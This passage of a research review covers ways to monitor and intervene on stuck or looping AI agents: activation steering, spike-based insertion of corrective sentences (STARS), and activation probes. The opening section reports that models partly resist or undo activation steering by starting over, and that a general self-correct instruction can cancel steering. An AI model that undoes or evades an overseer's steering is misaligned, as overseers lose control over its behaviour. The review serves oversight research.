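To look for a cause, the researchers paired the model's normal answers with the wrong questions and found 26 features whose activity differed between matching and mismatched pairs. Setting these features to zero during steering reduced the share of responses with repeated attempts by 25%, from 7.4% to 5.5%. Removing random features of similar activity did not reduce recovery. The features therefore contribute to the behaviour, but most of it remained without them. About half were more active on mismatched pairs and half on matching ones, so they do not form a simple detector of irrelevant text.

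The model may not need to detect the steering to start over, because reading its own off-topic text can be enough. McKenzie and colleagues gave the off-topic openings to the same model with the steering switched off. It started over in 7% to 13.5% of cases, compared with 2% to 3% with steering, and about 95% of its corrections succeeded, compared with about half with steering.

That does not fully explain how the model stays on topic afterwards. With the steering on, continuations scored 8.7 out of 100 on their own, 30.4 after a relevant opening, and 54.5 when the model continued from its own correction. The correction helped more than other relevant text of the same length, but the experiment could not show why.

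McKenzie and colleagues did not test helpful steering, but they warn that models may resist it too, because a model cannot distinguish it from harmful steering. If irrelevant text triggers the recovery, steering that keeps an agent on its task should trigger less of it. Resistance seems more likely when a vector pushes an agent away from a plan that its context still supports. For example, the coding agent might briefly open another file, reread its conclusion about dates.py and return to that file.

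An overseer can also encourage recovery by adding an instruction to stop and get back on track after going off-topic. This raised the share of responses with repeated attempts from 7.4% to 31.7%, and the share with successful recovery from 3.8% to 14.8%. A general instruction to self-correct may therefore undo steering, so it makes sense to check for this when combining the two.

### STARS: detecting a change inside, inserting a sentence

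An overseer can read a model's activations without changing them, then intervene with a written message. This approach might detect problems before they appear in the text, whereas Wink, Meta's system of automatic nudges, monitors only the trajectory.

Lee, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Inertia in Large Reasoning Models via Latent Spike Steering*, describe such a system, called STARS. It measures how much the activation changes from one token to the next, relative to its length:

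sₜ = ‖hₜ − hₜ₋₁‖ / ‖hₜ₋₁‖

A *spike* is a value well above the median for that model. Spikes alone are a poor sign of trouble. The researchers read the text around 151 spikes and found that 72.8% occurred at ordinary transitions, such as the start of a calculation, and 27.2% came with hesitation or repetition.

STARS therefore also tests whether the activation has sharply reversed direction. If it has, STARS compares the current activation with those stored at earlier reversals. A close match suggests a loop, and STARS inserts a passage that begins "Wait. This line of thinking is looping". If there is no close match, it inserts a passage that mentions a change of direction and prompts the model to check it against the problem.

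| Model and problems | Normal accuracy | Accuracy with STARS | Normal tokens | Tokens with STARS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B, mathematics with unusual conditions | 48.1% | 54.6% | 9,825 | 8,474 |
| DeepSeek 7B, altered logic puzzles | 40.0% | 44.2% | 9,646 | 5,429 |
| DeepSeek 7B, AIME 2025 | 39.3% | 43.3% | 14,060 | 14,179 |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2025 | 70.7% | 77.3% | 21,064 | 21,069 |
| Qwen3-4B, graduate-level science | 65.6% | 64.3% | 9,080 | 9,003 |

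STARS improved most results, but it reduced token use mainly on the altered problems, where models tend to reuse a familiar solution that no longer applies. On AIME, token use was almost unchanged.

Stopping at a spike worked much worse than inserting a sentence. A model can be confident of its next token while following the wrong approach, and when the software ended DeepSeek 7B's reasoning at a spike where the model was confident, accuracy fell to 33.1% on the math problems with unusual conditions and to 28.7% on AIME.

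The diagnosis seems to matter less. When Lee and colleagues swapped the two passages, so that the model received the text for a change of direction when a loop was suspected and vice versa, accuracy on the first set of problems was still 53.9%. The benefit may come mostly from prompting the model to reconsider. Inserting the same passages at random moments would show how much of the benefit depends on inserting them at the spikes.

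### The Cognitive Companion: a probe trained on 35 examples

In *The Cognitive Companion*, Khan and Khan (2026) used a probe to decide when an agent needs a written hint. They averaged the activations of Gemma 4 E4B over the last ten tokens of each reasoning step and trained the probe to separate steps that were on track from those that were looping, drifting or stuck. Checking the activations added no measurable running time because the model already computes them, while asking the model to assess its own recent steps added about 11%.

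The probe reached an AUROC of 0.84, meaning it had an 84% chance of scoring a randomly chosen bad step higher than a randomly chosen good one. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect probe would give 1. But the probe had only 35 examples, 10 of them bad, and each contained 2,560 numbers. Gemma itself had labelled them. The researchers also used these examples to choose the best of four layers, which makes the figure higher than it would be on new data. Of the 32 new examples they collected for their main test, only three were bad, too few to calculate an AUROC.

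The main test covered six tasks, with three runs per method. The table shows the change in average quality, measured in standard deviations.

| Task | Type | Hints triggered by self-assessment | Hints triggered by the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liar paradox | Prone to loops | +0.71 | +2.04 |
| Ship of Theseus | Prone to loops | −0.82 | −0.82 |
| Consciousness | Open-ended | +0.43 | +0.87 |
| Designing a start-up | Open-ended | 0.00 | 0.00 |
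| Choosing a database | Structured | −0.82 | 0.00 |
| Designing an algorithm | Structured | +0.77 | +0.73 |

Khan and Khan conclude that hints help on loop-prone and open-ended tasks and are neutral or harmful on structured ones. Their figures support this only weakly. They report an average of 0.00 for the probe on structured tasks, but the two results in the table average +0.37. The hints also worsened results on the Ship of Theseus task, although it was one of the two tasks chosen because they tend to cause loops.

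Gemma also judged its own work. In several experiments, the companion never intervened, yet the results were as good as or better than normal, which suggests that chance variation was about as large as many of the effects.

The hints did not improve the performance of two very small models, with 1 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, on any of three tasks, even though the companion intervened about once per run. Such models may be unable to use the advice. But the test measured quality mainly by the length and apparent completeness of the answer, so it could have missed an improvement.

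### What remains untested on stuck agents

Activation steering can change what an agent does, but no published experiment appears to compare it with a nudge or a restart on the same stuck agents. In an example from *RealControlBench* (2026), a model called a tool with a stock symbol that the user had not provided. When steered towards clarification, the model asked which stock the user meant and then used the answer. The same steering could help an agent that is stuck because it lacks a fact.

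The nearest comparison comes from Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Procedural Memory*. They built vectors from an agent's earlier attempts at similar tasks, in some cases by contrasting useful steps with repeated or invalid commands. They compared steering the agent with these vectors to giving it written guidance in four simulated environments, including a household and a web shop. The table shows average scores.

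| Model | No help | Steering | Written workflows | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCPM3-4B | 22.6 | 28.9 | 32.7 | 34.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 28.1 | 31.4 | 34.2 | 37.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 30.6 | 36.3 | 37.9 | 41.9 |

Written workflows helped more than steering in all three models, and combining the two helped most. The steering vector had to match the task. A single vector averaged over all the tasks lowered Qwen3-8B's score to 22.8, well below its score without help. But the agents received the steering or workflows from the start, whether or not they were stuck, so the results are better evidence about preventing poor steps than about rescuing a stuck agent.

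*Representation Transitions Reveal Emerging Safety Risks in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a security experiment that started from saved agent runs. Steering beat a one-line reminder, 68% to 52%, but only at a hand-tuned layer and strength. It also left no trace in the transcript.

*From Uncertainty to Action* (2026) compares four kinds of help at the same steps of the same runs, but all four are written messages. The same design would suit the missing experiment on steering. When a detector finds an agent stuck, researchers could save the agent and its files, make several copies, and give one a nudge, one a restart, one a steering vector and one no help. Counting how many copies finish the task correctly under each condition would show whether steering helps agents succeed or only makes them repeat themselves less.
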